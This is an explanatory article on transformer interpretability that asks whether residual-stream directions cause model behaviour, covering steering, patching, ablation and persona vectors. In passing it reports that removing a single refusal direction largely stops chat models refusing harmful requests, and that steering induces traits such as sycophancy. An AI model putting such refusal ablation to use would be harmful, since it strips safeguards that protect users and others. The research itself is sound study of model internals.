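# Is the residual stream the universal causal locus of transformer behaviour? What single-task steering results show

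## How a transformer passes information along, and how researchers intervene

Transformers are the neural networks behind almost all current language models. For every token in a text (a word or a piece of one), a transformer keeps a long vector of numbers called the residual stream, which each layer of the network reads and adds to. Researchers can change the model's answer by adding their own vector to the stream partway through. These experiments raise the question of where a model's behaviour comes from. The residual stream may be the causal locus of behaviour in general, meaning the place where an edit changes what the model does through the process the model normally uses. Alternatively, different behaviours may come from different parts of the network, in varying mixtures, while the stream mostly carries results from one part to the next.

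*They Infer What You Meant* (2026), a study of how models handle a user's intent, contains a typical experiment. Some users who share something want only an acknowledgement, not feedback. On 60 test items of this kind, Qwen-3B, a small open-weight model, gave only an acknowledgement 65 per cent of the time. Without changing the prompts or the model's weights, the researchers then added one fixed vector to the residual stream at layer 30, at the last token position, while the model wrote its reply. The figure rose to 82 per cent at half strength and 98 per cent at full strength. At one and a half times full strength the replies became incoherent, and the researchers excluded those runs.

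We need to work out what the rest of the network does with an added vector before we can conclude from this that the vector is the model's representation of what the user wants, or that layer 30 determines the outcome. This takes a little arithmetic.

### One layer, written out

The model first looks up each token in an embedding table, which gives a vector of $d$ numbers, usually a few thousand. This is the residual stream at the start, $h_0$. Each token position (each place in the sequence) has its own vector, and the model updates all of them layer by layer. Writing $h_\ell$ for the stream after layer $\ell$, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, describe a standard layer as two additions:

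$$m_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1})$$

$$h_\ell = m_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(m_\ell)$$

$\mathrm{Attn}_\ell$ is the summed output of the layer's attention heads, and $\mathrm{MLP}_\ell$ is the output of a small feed-forward network, or multi-layer perceptron (MLP). Heads and MLPs are components, meaning parts that read the stream and write to it. The MLP normally reads the stream after the heads have added to it, but in some models, such as Google's PaLM, it reads $h_{\ell-1}$ instead (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026, *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*).

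An attention head moves information between positions. At position $i$, its query matrix $W_Q$ turns the stream into a query $q_i$. At every position $j$ up to and including $i$, its key matrix $W_K$ produces a key $k_j$. The match between query and key sets a weight,

$$a_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\right),$$

where $d_{\text{head}}$ is the length of the query and key vectors and the softmax makes the weights positive and has them sum to one. The head then adds

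$$W_O \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, W_V h_j$$

to the stream at position $i$. So the queries and keys determine where the head takes information from, while the value matrix $W_V$ and the output matrix $W_O$ determine what it copies over. Within one pass through the model, attention is the only route from one position to another. A vector added at an early token has no influence on the next word unless some head carries its effect forward.

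An MLP works on each position separately. It computes $W_2\,\sigma(W_1 m + b_1) + b_2$, where $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function, such as one that sets negative numbers to zero. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe this neuron by neuron. Each neuron compares the stream with one vector and adds a second vector to the stream, in proportion to how strongly the neuron fired. Neurons far outnumber heads and MLP blocks. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, count 234 heads and MLP blocks in Gemma 2 2B and 1,188 in Qwen3 4B, but between 229,376 and 350,208 MLP neurons in the models they study, all of which are small by current standards.

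The equations leave out normalisation, the rescaling that every component in modern models applies to the stream before reading it. One common version, LayerNorm, subtracts the mean of the $d$ numbers and divides by their standard deviation. Another, RMSNorm, skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. Interpretability papers usually drop this step from the notation, which is harmless for most purposes but matters for large edits. If a researcher adds a very long vector, the rescaling shrinks everything else that the next component reads.

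After the last layer $L$, the model normalises the stream once more and multiplies it by an unembedding matrix $W_U$, which gives one score, a logit, for each word in the vocabulary. A softmax turns the logits into probabilities for the next token:

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_L)\big)$$

Because every layer only adds, the final stream is one long sum:

$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\big(\mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(m_\ell)\big)$$

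Ferrando and colleagues use this sum to divide a prediction's logits among the components and so estimate how much a given head directly contributed to a given word. But the terms are not independent, because each component computes its output from a stream that already contains the earlier outputs. Changing one early term therefore changes many of the later ones.

### Building and adding a steering vector

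Steering means changing behaviour while the model runs by editing its activations, usually by adding a scaled vector. The commonest recipe for the vector is the difference in means. A researcher collects prompts that elicit the behaviour (group B) and prompts that do not (group A), records the stream at one layer for each prompt, and subtracts one average from the other. In the form that *Kernelized Activation Steering* (2026) gives,

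$$v = \frac{1}{n_B}\sum_{j} b_j - \frac{1}{n_A}\sum_{i} a_i ,$$

where $a_i$ and $b_j$ are the recorded activations and $n_A$ and $n_B$ the numbers of prompts. The edit itself is

$$h' = h + \alpha v ,$$

with $\alpha$ setting the strength. Researchers typically choose the layer by trying several on held-out data. The reason for averaging, according to *Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training* (2026), is that variation unrelated to the behaviour washes out over many samples. That holds for variation that both groups share. If the prompts in group B also happen to be longer or ruder, the length or the rudeness ends up in $v$ as well.

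A hypothetical residual stream with only two numbers illustrates the procedure. Two prompts that the model answers give the activations $(0, 1)$ and $(2, -1)$, with mean $(1, 0)$. Two prompts that it refuses give $(3, 5)$ and $(5, 3)$, with mean $(4, 4)$. Subtracting the first mean from the second gives the steering vector towards refusal, $v = (3, 4)$, which has length 5. In this example, the model must open its reply with "Sorry" or "Sure", and the gap between their logits ("Sorry" minus "Sure") is the sum of the two numbers minus 4, leaving out normalisation. A new, harmless prompt gives $h = (-1, 2)$, so the gap is $-3$ and "Sorry" has a probability of 5 per cent. Adding half of $v$ gives $(0.5, 4)$, a gap of $0.5$ and a probability of 62 per cent. Adding all of $v$ gives $(2, 6)$, a gap of 4 and a probability of 98 per cent.

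The readout in this toy model responds to the direction $(1, 1)$. The vector $v$ points in a somewhat different direction, $(3, 4)$, but works because it has a large component along $(1, 1)$. The vector $(7, 0)$ would have worked just as well. It moves $h$ to $(6, 2)$ and gives "Sorry" the same 98 per cent probability, although no comparison between these four prompts yields it.

The natural scale of an edit is the size of the change that occurs when the model itself moves from one behaviour to the other. In the toy model, the prompts that the model answers average 0.6 along the unit vector $(0.6, 0.8)$ and those it refuses average 5.6, so the natural scale is 5. An edit with $\alpha = 1$ moves $h$ from 1 to 6, close to the refused prompts, while $\alpha = 3$ moves it to 16, far from any value in either group.

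Papers differ on what counts as one unit of strength, so their coefficients are hard to compare. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) studies a direction that tracks the language of the text. Its unit is the mean displacement between the source and target languages, and it tries strengths from 0 to 30. *They Infer What You Meant* uses the average length of an activation at the layer, so its full-strength edit at layer 30 was large, about as long as the vector it was added to.

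Steering methods also differ in where they edit. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes the standard methods. Activation Addition computes a vector from a single pair of contrasting prompts and adds it at one token position. Contrastive Activation Addition averages over many pairs and adds the result at every position during generation. Inference-Time Intervention edits the outputs of selected attention heads, so "steering" does not always mean editing the residual stream as a whole.

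### Patching, ablation and probing

Patching replaces an activation in one run with the activation from another run. Take the prompts "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Italy is". A researcher runs the first, but at one chosen site (a head, say, or the stream at one layer and position) inserts what the second produced there, and lets the rest of the computation proceed. Barez and colleagues define the effect as

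$$s_S(x) = M\big(f(x)\big) - M\big(f(x_{[S \leftarrow \tilde{h}_S]})\big),$$

where $S$ is the site, $\tilde{h}_S$ the inserted activation and $M$ a score such as the logit of "Paris" minus that of "Rome". Patching measures how much of the difference between the two answers depends on the difference between the two prompts at that site. What goes in is an activation that the model really produced, if for another prompt, whereas a steering vector can push the stream to places where no prompt takes it.

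Ablation removes something to see what is lost. The researcher can set a component's output to zero, or to its average over many inputs. To ablate a single direction with unit vector $\hat{v}$, one subtracts the part of the stream that lies along it:

$$h \leftarrow h - (h \cdot \hat{v})\,\hat{v}$$

In the toy model this takes the refused prompt $(3, 5)$ to $(-0.48, 0.36)$, and the probability of "Sorry" falls from 98 per cent to under 2. Any large removal damages a network to some extent, so a good experiment compares the removal with a matched one. Li and Subramani ablate a random set of components of the same number and type. *Steering the Language Axis* uses the corresponding control for steering, a random vector of the same length. Patching and ablation can also be used to control a model's behaviour. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, point out that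 the operation is the same as in an experiment and only the purpose differs.

A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict some property from activations, such as whether a sentence is true. High accuracy means that the information is present in a form the classifier can extract, but not that the model uses it, since later layers may not depend on it. Researchers can also add a linear probe's weight vector to the stream, which is how the Qwen-3B experiment got its steering vector. However, the direction that best separates the classes is not always the best one for steering. In *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), which studies how a model handles conflicting instructions, the direction that separated the classes most cleanly reached a steering score of only 0.156, while an average of four probe directions peaked at 0.530.

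### Sufficiency and necessity

An edit is sufficient for a behaviour if making it produces the behaviour, and a site is necessary if removing it abolishes the behaviour. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains that patching a clean activation into a corrupted run tests whether the site is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while patching a corrupted activation into a clean run tests whether the site is necessary to maintain it.

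The two tests can give conflicting results. If two heads each supply the answer on their own, restoring either one recovers the behaviour, but removing only one has no effect. If the model needs both heads, removing either one abolishes the behaviour, and restoring only one does not bring it back. So an ablation that leaves behaviour unchanged does not prove that the site is unused, because another site may supply the same information.

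*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) applies both tests to one direction. Adding the direction produced the behaviour being studied, a derailed kind of reply. For the second test, it was removed at all 80 layers of the model, because later layers can write it back in. This cut derailed replies from 21 of 50 to 9 in one half of the data, and from 23 of 50 to 5 in the other. The direction clearly matters, but as is usual in these experiments, it is only partly necessary, since between a tenth and a fifth of the items still derailed without it.

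Sufficiency is also a weaker claim for a steering vector than for a set of components. Barez and colleagues call a set of components sufficient only if it reproduces the behaviour while everything outside it runs on activations from a corrupted input. Steering leaves the rest of the model running as usual. The vector is therefore sufficient together with every head and MLP downstream of it, and the experiment does not measure how much those components contribute to the behaviour.

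### The two views

On the residual-stream view, directions in the stream are the causal basis of behaviour across tasks. A concept such as refusal corresponds to a direction, later components respond to the stream vector's position along it, and changing that position changes the model's behaviour.

On the component view, behaviour comes from attention heads, MLP neurons and particular token positions, in a mix that varies by behaviour. The stream is the channel between them. Certain components write a direction into it, and others read that direction. Researchers who take this view look for circuits, which are small sets of connected components responsible for a given behaviour.

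Few researchers assert the first view outright in its universal form. *Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training* says that "many" high-level behaviours lie along approximately linear directions, and gives sentiment, truthfulness, refusal and task identity as examples. The universal claim is more often an inference from striking results. *VIAS* (2026), which presents a method for steering models towards several values at once, reasonably infers that editing the stream changes what the model does, since every layer reads and writes it. Some write-ups go further and conclude from a vector that reliably shifts refusal that the model "has a refusal variable". *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) describes this as the usual wording and objects to it, because the experiment shows only that the vector controls the output, and calling it one of the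 model's own variables takes assumptions that the experiment did not test. Once a few such variables have been reported, each from its own best layer, it is easy to conclude that behaviour in general works like this. Barez and colleagues advise caution even about refusal, since a direction that steers it may not be the only structure in the model that affects refusal, and may not capture everything the model represents about it.

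## What the architecture alone guarantees

Part of the appeal of the residual-stream view comes from the architecture. In a standard transformer, nothing that the model computes can affect the next word without passing through the stream. The argument has four premises, which follow from the equations for a layer:

1. The prompt enters the model only through the embedding vectors that start the stream.
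2. Every attention head and MLP takes its input only from the stream.
3. Every head and MLP sends its output only to the stream.
4. The probabilities for the next token depend only on the final stream vector at the last position.

Take the boundary after any layer $\ell$, and let $H_\ell(x)$ stand for the stream vectors of all positions at that boundary when the model runs on prompt $x$. The remaining layers, the final normalisation and the unembedding together make up a fixed function $G_\ell$ of those vectors:

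$$p(x) = G_\ell\big(H_\ell(x)\big)$$

Suppose a second prompt, $x'$, has the same number of tokens as $x$, so that every vector has a counterpart at the same position. A researcher runs $x$, stops at the boundary and swaps in all the vectors from $H_\ell(x')$. The rest of the model then computes $G_\ell(H_\ell(x'))$, which is exactly the output for $x'$. If the model is partway through a reply, the swap must also cover the stored keys and values for earlier tokens, because the later layers would otherwise still use the ones computed from the old prompt.

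Liang and colleagues state a proposition they call residual stream primacy. It holds that in a standard transformer that normalises the stream before each component reads it, the stream is "the unique channel through which components communicate across layers and positions". In *CausalGym*, a benchmark for methods of finding causally relevant features, Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024) call the stream an information bottleneck, because anything in the input that affects the output has to be present at some token position in every layer. The bottleneck is wide, however. A stream vector of 4,096 sixteen-bit numbers has 65,536 bits, while picking one token from a vocabulary of 128,000 takes about 17.

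### Why this is not a discovery about behaviour

Replacing one prompt's entire residual stream at some layer with another prompt's makes the model produce the other prompt's output, whatever the task or the weights. This is true even of a transformer with random weights, whose output is gibberish. Making the swap before layer 1 is equivalent to typing in the other prompt, and making it after the last layer is equivalent to copying over the other prompt's answer. If the experiment failed in a standard model, the likely explanation would be a bug in the code.

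A full swap is also far larger than any steering edit. With a 20-token prompt and vectors of 4,096 numbers, it replaces 81,920 numbers. Adding a steering vector at the last position changes at most 4,096 of them, and moves them along a single line. We cannot predict the effect of this smaller edit from the guarantee.

Arora and colleagues infer more from the bottleneck than the architecture guarantees. They argue that any input feature that influences the output should have a causally effective subspace in at least one token position in every layer. For a two-valued feature, such as singular or plural, they expect a single direction to be enough. But a model could split the information between positions, or store it in a form that no single direction captures. Suppose that a model answers "yes" only when two of the numbers in its stream, taken as a vector, have a length below 1. Four prompts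 that it answers with "no" give $(3, 0)$, $(-3, 0)$, $(0, 3)$ and $(0, -3)$. Swapping in $(0, 0)$ from a "yes" prompt changes all four answers. But adding a fixed vector cannot bring all four below length 1, and removing any one direction leaves at least two of them above it. The difference in means is zero, because both groups average $(0, 0)$.

Arora and colleagues have a separate reason to expect directions to work: the linear representation hypothesis, that models store concepts in linear subspaces. They test it on 29 linguistic tasks, such as choosing "is" after "author" and "are" after "authors". They take two prompts, swap the part of the stream that lies along one direction at one position, and measure how far the odds shift towards the other prompt's answer. In the open model Pythia-6.9B, a random direction had an average effect of 0.01 on their log-odds scale. The difference in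 means reached 2.91, and a direction optimised for the effect itself reached 9.95. Nothing in the architecture distinguishes these directions, so the differences come from what the model learned in training. The top score should be discounted somewhat, because the same optimisation can also make a model produce arbitrary pairings of inputs and outputs. After the researchers corrected for this, the direction from a linear probe scored 3.79, higher than the optimised direction's 2.48.

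### A two-token example

A toy model shows how an edit at one position can fail where the full swap succeeds. It has two layers and keeps two numbers at each position. The first is the token's own value, and the second starts at 0 at both positions. The prompt is a country followed by "capital". "France" has the value 3, "Italy" $-3$ and "capital" 1. Layer 1 adds nothing. In layer 2, a head at position 2 puts almost all its attention on position 1 and copies the first number there into the second number at position 2. The model's output depends on this copied number, which is the logit of "Paris" minus that of "Rome", again leaving out normalisation.

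On the French prompt, position 2 goes from $(1, 0)$ to $(1, 3)$ and "Paris" gets a probability of 95 per cent. On the Italian prompt it goes from $(1, 0)$ to $(1, -3)$ and "Rome" gets 95 per cent. A researcher now runs the French prompt and patches in vectors from the Italian run, with these results:

| Patched positions | Patch after layer 1 | Patch after layer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Position 1 only | Rome | Paris |
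| Position 2 only | Paris | Rome |
| Both | Rome | Rome |

After layer 1, patching position 2 alone fails because its vector is the same in both runs. The information about the country is still at position 1. After layer 2, the head has copied that information to position 2, and patching position 1 no longer makes a difference. The architecture guarantees only the bottom row. Real models also pass information along in stages. Arora and colleagues found that Pythia-1B does this for two difficult grammatical constructions.

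Steering can succeed at a site where patching fails. If the researcher adds $(0, -6)$ to position 2 after layer 1, the head's later addition of 3 brings the gap to $-3$, and the model answers "Rome" with 95 per cent probability. Position 2 contained no information about the country when the edit was made. Successful steering at a site therefore does not prove that the model keeps the relevant information there.

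### Editing a head and editing the stream

Some steering methods edit the outputs of attention heads, which may look like evidence for the component view. Often, though, the edit is equivalent to adding a vector to the stream. Let $z_i$ be the weighted sum of values that a head has collected at position $i$, before the output matrix $W_O$. Adding a vector $u$ gives

$$W_O(z_i + u) = W_O z_i + W_O u ,$$

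so the result is the same as adding the fixed vector $W_O u$ to the stream at position $i$, just after the heads have written to it. The same goes for MLP neurons. Raising a neuron's activation by some amount adds that multiple of the neuron's output vector. The equality breaks down in models that normalise a sublayer's output before adding it to the stream, as Gemma 2 does, because the normalisation rescales $u$ together with whatever else the sublayer produced.

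A change to the stream is harder to reproduce by changing a single head's output. A head can only write vectors of the form $W_O u$. If $u$ has 128 entries and the stream has 4,096 dimensions, these vectors span at most 128 of those dimensions. Most vectors that a researcher might add to the stream could not have come from any single head.

Some edits to heads have effects that no fixed stream vector can reproduce. Rescaling is one example. Doubling the head's output in the two-token model adds 3 to the gap on the French prompt and subtracts 3 on the Italian one. The effect of ablating a head also depends on the prompt, because ablation removes whatever the head would have written. The same is true of changing queries or keys, which alters where the head takes its information from. If the head at position 2 attended to its own position, it would copy the 1 there, and the gap would fall by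 2 on the French prompt and rise by 4 on the Italian one. These effects still travel through the stream, and a researcher could work out afterwards which vector would have had the same effect on any one prompt, but the next prompt would need a different vector.

Both views are consistent with all of this, but they differ on what determines the behaviour. In the two-token model, proponents of the residual-stream view would emphasise the second number at position 2, which sets the answer, while proponents of the component view would emphasise the head that fills in that number.

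### Why adding a vector does not have a linear effect

Because the stream is a running sum, it is tempting to conclude that a vector added early will simply turn up in the sum later on, with a proportional effect. John Hewitt, a computer scientist at Columbia University, argues against this in *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*. If a researcher adds $v$ after layer $q$, the stream after a later layer $\ell$ becomes

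$$h'_\ell = h_\ell + v + \sum_{k=q+1}^{\ell}\big(\Delta'_k - \Delta_k\big),$$

where $\Delta_k$ is what layer $k$ wrote originally and $\Delta'_k$ is what it writes now that its input has changed. The last term has no simple relation to $v$. Hewitt attributes this mainly to the nonlinear functions in the MLPs and to normalisation, though attention also brings in information from other positions.

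Doubling the strength of an edit to the stream can reverse its effect, even if only one later neuron responds to it. Suppose the neuron is inactive while some number $x$ in the stream is at most 2, and above that subtracts three times the excess from $x$. Starting from $x = 0$, adding 1 gives a final value of 1 and adding 2 gives 2, but adding 4 gives $4 - 3 \times 2 = -2$.

Hewitt also points out that the state of any neural network can be written as a sum of contributions from all the layers so far. In a network with no residual connections, the latest layer has a weight of one and the others have a weight of zero. Being able to write the state as a sum therefore doesn't show that a network is linear in a useful sense.

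He accepts that adding vectors often works, since additive edits do approximate changes to high-level concepts to some extent. He suggests that residual connections may make it easier for training to find functions that respond well to these edits. But he objects to citing the architecture as a reason to trust such methods, which he thinks should be judged by their results. In the Qwen-3B experiment, for example, only measurements could have shown the strength at which the replies would become incoherent.

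### Models with several residual streams

Some recent models no longer have a single residual stream. With hyper-connections, which Zhu and colleagues introduced in 2024, a model keeps several parallel streams for each token. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a family of large open-weight models, gives the update as

$$X_{\ell+1} = B_\ell X_\ell + C_\ell\, F_\ell(A_\ell X_\ell).$$

Here $X_\ell$ holds the streams (four in these models), and $F_\ell$ is an attention or MLP sublayer. The weights $A_\ell$ combine the streams into one input vector, $C_\ell$ distributes the output over the streams, and $B_\ell$ mixes the streams with one another. A standard transformer has one stream, and all these weights equal one.

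*mHC* (2025), another DeepSeek paper, explains that unrestricted mixing can amplify or weaken signals without limit over many layers, which makes large-scale training unstable. Its remedy, manifold-constrained hyper-connections (mHC), requires the entries of $B_\ell$ to be non-negative and each row and column to sum to one.

Several large open-weight models now use such designs. DeepSeek (2026) released V4-Pro and V4-Flash in April 2026, both with four streams. The later V4.1-Flash also has four, according to Sebastian Raschka, who writes about model architectures. Tencent's *Hy4 Preview* has four as well, in a variant called identity hyper-connections, according to its model card. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next has four branches and does not mix them. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) reports that one of these branches carries information from the first layer to layers beyond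 the tenth, while typical connections on the other three span only a few layers.

In these models, "adding a vector to the residual stream" is ambiguous. If a researcher adds $v$ to one stream, the next sublayer's input changes by $v$ times the weight that $A_\ell$ gives to that stream, which may be close to zero. The weights also depend on the token, and the edit itself can alter them. Adding $v$ to all four streams is more predictable in one respect, because the rows of $B_\ell$ sum to one, so mixing leaves the added vector unchanged. The equivalence between head edits and stream edits also weakens, because $W_O u$ now reaches each stream with a weight from $C_\ell$ that varies by token.

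Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *Ablate and Rescue*, trained a four-stream mHC model with 781 million parameters and tested whether its streams are interchangeable. They set two streams to zero at a given layer, keeping the mixing weights fixed at their normal values, and measured how much this disturbed the next-token probabilities. They then restored one of the two streams and measured how much of the disturbance went away. Streams 0 and 2 were largely interchangeable: restoring stream 0 alone removed 80.61 per cent of the disturbance, and restoring stream 2 alone removed 74.78 per cent. Streams 1 and 3 were less evenly matched, although their representations were fairly similar. Restoring stream 3 removed 82.42 per cent of the disturbance, while restoring stream 1 removed only 66.56 per cent.

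The experiment provides little evidence about particular behaviours, because the model was too weak for most factual tests. Only 65 of 21,919 prompts passed the check that the model had learned the answer, so Peng and colleagues measured changes in the whole probability distribution instead.

In *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) studied a much larger model, the 284-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V4-Flash. A typical sublayer effectively used about two of the four streams, but which two changed with depth. Streams 0 and 1 had the largest reading weight at 32 of the 44 sublayers in the network's first half, and streams 2 and 3 had the largest at 36 of the 42 in the second half. A vector that works on one stream early in the network may therefore have little effect on the same stream deeper in.

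The researchers also let each sublayer write only to the two streams with the largest weights for that token. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, barely changed, from 85.44 to 85.41 per cent. On GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, it fell from 95.75 to 58.15 per cent. Even edits to the streams as a whole can therefore affect some tasks much more than others.

The structural argument still holds with several streams if $H_\ell$ includes all of them. Other architectural changes weaken it more. In *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), a 40-layer model, the upper 20 layers compute the keys and values for long-range attention from the stream after layer 20. If a researcher swaps every stream vector after layer 30, the remaining layers still read long-range keys and values computed from the original prompt. The model also looks up short token sequences in large tables at two points,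 using the tokens themselves rather than the stream. DeepSeek-V4 has a smaller bypass of the stream. Its MLP layers consist of many small networks called experts, and in the first three layers the token's identity determines which experts run.

*Depth Memory* (2026) describes Attention Residuals, a design from the Kimi team in which each layer's input is a weighted average of the embedding and all earlier layers' outputs, with weights that depend on those outputs. The state at a layer boundary is therefore the whole collection of earlier outputs rather than a single running total that can be edited, and a vector added to one of those outputs reaches each later layer with a different weight. Liang and colleagues say their proposition applies directly to most current models, but they exclude designs with several streams, depth-weighted connections, or shared keys and values.

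### Four claims about the stream

The statement that the residual stream controls behaviour can mean four different things, in rising order of strength:

1. Everything passes through the stream. This is true of a standard transformer by design. DeepSeek's token lookups are an exception.

2. The full state at one layer boundary determines the output. This is also true of a standard transformer, whatever its weights. It asks for slightly more, because a model could send all its information through the stream and still let late layers read an early state, as V4.1-Flash does with its keys and values.

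3. Single directions control particular behaviours. Whether they do depends on what the model learned in training, so researchers have to establish it by experiment for each behaviour and model. A success also belongs to the layer and token positions where the researcher made the edit.

4. Single directions control all behaviours. This is the residual-stream view in its universal form, and it does not follow from the architecture. Good evidence for it would come from a wide range of behaviours, chosen before anyone knew whether steering worked on them. A collection of published successes is weaker evidence, since researchers may have tried other behaviours, failed to steer them and reported nothing.

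## The case that residual-stream directions cause behaviour

Supporters of the residual-stream view rely on a theory of how models represent concepts and on many successful experiments, because they cannot derive the view from the architecture.

### Concepts as directions

The theory is the linear representation hypothesis. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) gives it a simple form. A text involves concepts $C_1, \dots, C_n$, each concept has its own vector $c_i$, and the hidden state is their sum:

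$$h = \sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i$$

If this is right, steering should work. Suppose the prompts in group B involve one concept that those in group A lack, with vector $c$, and the groups are otherwise alike on average. Subtracting group A's mean from group B's then cancels all the other terms and leaves exactly $c$. Adding $c$ to the stream on a prompt from group A, at the positions where the concept would have appeared, produces the same state, and therefore the same output, as if the prompt had involved the concept. On this account, a steering vector changes a quantity that the model already computes and uses.

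Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trace the hypothesis to word embeddings from 2013, in which the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" roughly equals "man" minus "woman". They count two new papers that mentioned the hypothesis by name in 2022 and 447 in 2025. They distinguish a strong version, that all features are linear directions, from a weak version, that some are. The strong version is false, since GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, for example, represent the days of the week as a circle. The weak version is almost impossible to refute, because finding a feature that isn't linear doesn't rule out that others are.

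The residual-stream view requires only that the features that set a model's behaviour be directions; other features can take other shapes. It is reasonable to hope that this holds, because politeness and flattery come in degrees, which suits a line better than the days of the week, which repeat in a cycle.

A failure to find a direction may also mean that the researcher looked for the wrong concept. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues studied a small model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes that classified the piece on a square as black or white were right only 62 to 75 per cent of the time. Accuracy rose to 99 per cent at the fourth of seven layers when the probes instead classified the piece as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent.

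The mathematical support for the hypothesis is narrower than the experimental support. According to Lee and colleagues, the main proofs apply only to the last layer, just before the unembedding. Probes and steering vectors usually work best in the middle layers, and nobody has yet explained why.

### Early steering results

Activation addition provided early evidence that residual-stream directions affect behaviour. Alexander Turner and colleagues introduced it in 2023 and used it to turn negative text positive and to make text less toxic, in models that included GPT-2 XL. Nina Rimsky and colleagues followed in 2024 with contrastive activation addition, which they applied to Llama 2. Both methods require only examples with and without the behaviour, so researchers don't need to know which heads or neurons produce it. Also in 2024, Anthropic researchers found a feature for the Golden Gate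 Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet and steered the model's replies towards the bridge by increasing the feature's activation.

The best-known result is from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), which reports that each chat model it covers has one direction that is both necessary and sufficient for refusing. Adding the direction makes the model refuse harmless requests, and removing it largely stops the model from refusing harmful ones. Most steering papers test only sufficiency, so this is unusually strong evidence. However, the direction was removed throughout the network rather than at one layer, so the finding supports a single direction for refusal but not a single place in the network where refusal is determined.

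Later work suggests that refusal involves more than a single direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 categories of refusal, including refusals on safety grounds and refusals because the model lacks an ability. The categories had distinct directions, with safety and content-policy refusals closer to each other than to the rest. Yet steering along any of these directions led to much the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal. The paper's explanation is that all the categories share a core of refusal features, while other features affect the style of the refusal. This is compatible with the residual-stream view, since refusal still behaves like one adjustable quantity. But several directions adjust it, and none stands out as the one the model itself uses.

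### Character traits

Persona vectors extend the method to character traits, such as sycophancy and a tendency to hallucinate. Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced them in 2025. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) describes how to compute them. The model answers questions under instructions that elicit the trait and under instructions that suppress it. A second model scores each answer for the trait and for coherence, and the researchers discard answers that score too low. They then average the residual stream over the tokens of the remaining answers in each set and take the difference between the two means.

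Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, applied this recipe to 53 traits in two open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. Some traits were general, such as sarcasm, and others were specific to clinicians, schoolteachers or AI agents. They added each vector at several layers in turn, at up to 2.5 times the difference in means, and a judge model scored the replies from 0 to 100. They called a trait natural if it scored at least 70 without steering and gained at most 10 points with steering. Traits that started below 70 were steerable if they gained at least 10 points, and intractable if they gained less or the recipe gave no usable signal.

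| | Qwen3-8B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | 24 | 29 |
| Steerable | 28 | 18 |
| Intractable | 1 | 5 |

(One trait is missing for gpt-oss-20b, because the model would not produce examples of it.)

The natural traits are weak evidence against steering because they had little room to rise. All nine agent traits, such as resourcefulness, were natural in both models. *PERSONA* (2026) reports similar ceilings for traits that training encourages, such as dependability, but its vectors generally produced steady increases as steering strength rose.

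The labels depend on edits well beyond the natural scale, which is a strength of 1 for a difference in means. Zeng and colleagues also did not compare their vectors with random vectors of the same length, and they describe their claims as behavioral rather than mechanistic.

Their test of pairs bears more directly on the idea that the stream is a sum of concepts. If it is, adding two vectors should produce both traits. They tried all 171 pairs of the 19 general traits in Qwen3-8B, at layer 20. Both traits came through in 64 pairs, one prevailed in 67, and both weakened in the remaining 40. Both traits were steerable in all 40 of those pairs. This is a worse result than simple addition predicts, but each vector was at 2.5 times its natural scale, so the size of the combined edit may have caused some of the interference.

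A direction that exists only because of the researchers' method would be poor evidence for the view. Moskvoretskii and colleagues traced four traits (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) through 17 checkpoints from the pretraining of OLMo-3-7B, using random and shuffled vectors as controls. The first usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22 per cent of pretraining, long before the model learned to act as an assistant. Vectors from early checkpoints still steered the finished assistant. The traits did not all develop together, and humour had barely emerged by the end of pretraining. The findings broadly held in a second model, Apertus-8B.

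This continuity suggests that the vectors capture something real. But the earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones, an angle of more than 70 degrees. A vector can evidently steer a trait even when it points well away from the direction the same method finds later.

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction that tracks how far a model is in its default character. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and computed average activations for each role. The axis is the default assistant's average minus the mean of the role averages. Steering away from the assistant at one middle layer made all three models more likely to take on a role completely. When asked where it came from while playing an economist, the unsteered Qwen model said Alibaba had developed it, and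 the steered model said it was born in São Paulo.

Some of their evidence involves no editing. In simulated conversations, the models stayed near the assistant end of the axis when the topic was coding, but drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI. In a separate two-turn test, the model's position on the axis in the first turn correlated moderately ($r$ between 0.39 and 0.52) with how often it gave harmful answers in the second. A direction that tracks behaviour without steering is better evidence for the residual-stream view than one that only changes behaviour when steered, although the role the model was playing may have influenced both measurements.

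To keep models in character, the researchers used an edit called activation capping:

$$h \leftarrow h - v\,\min(h \cdot v - \tau,\ 0)$$

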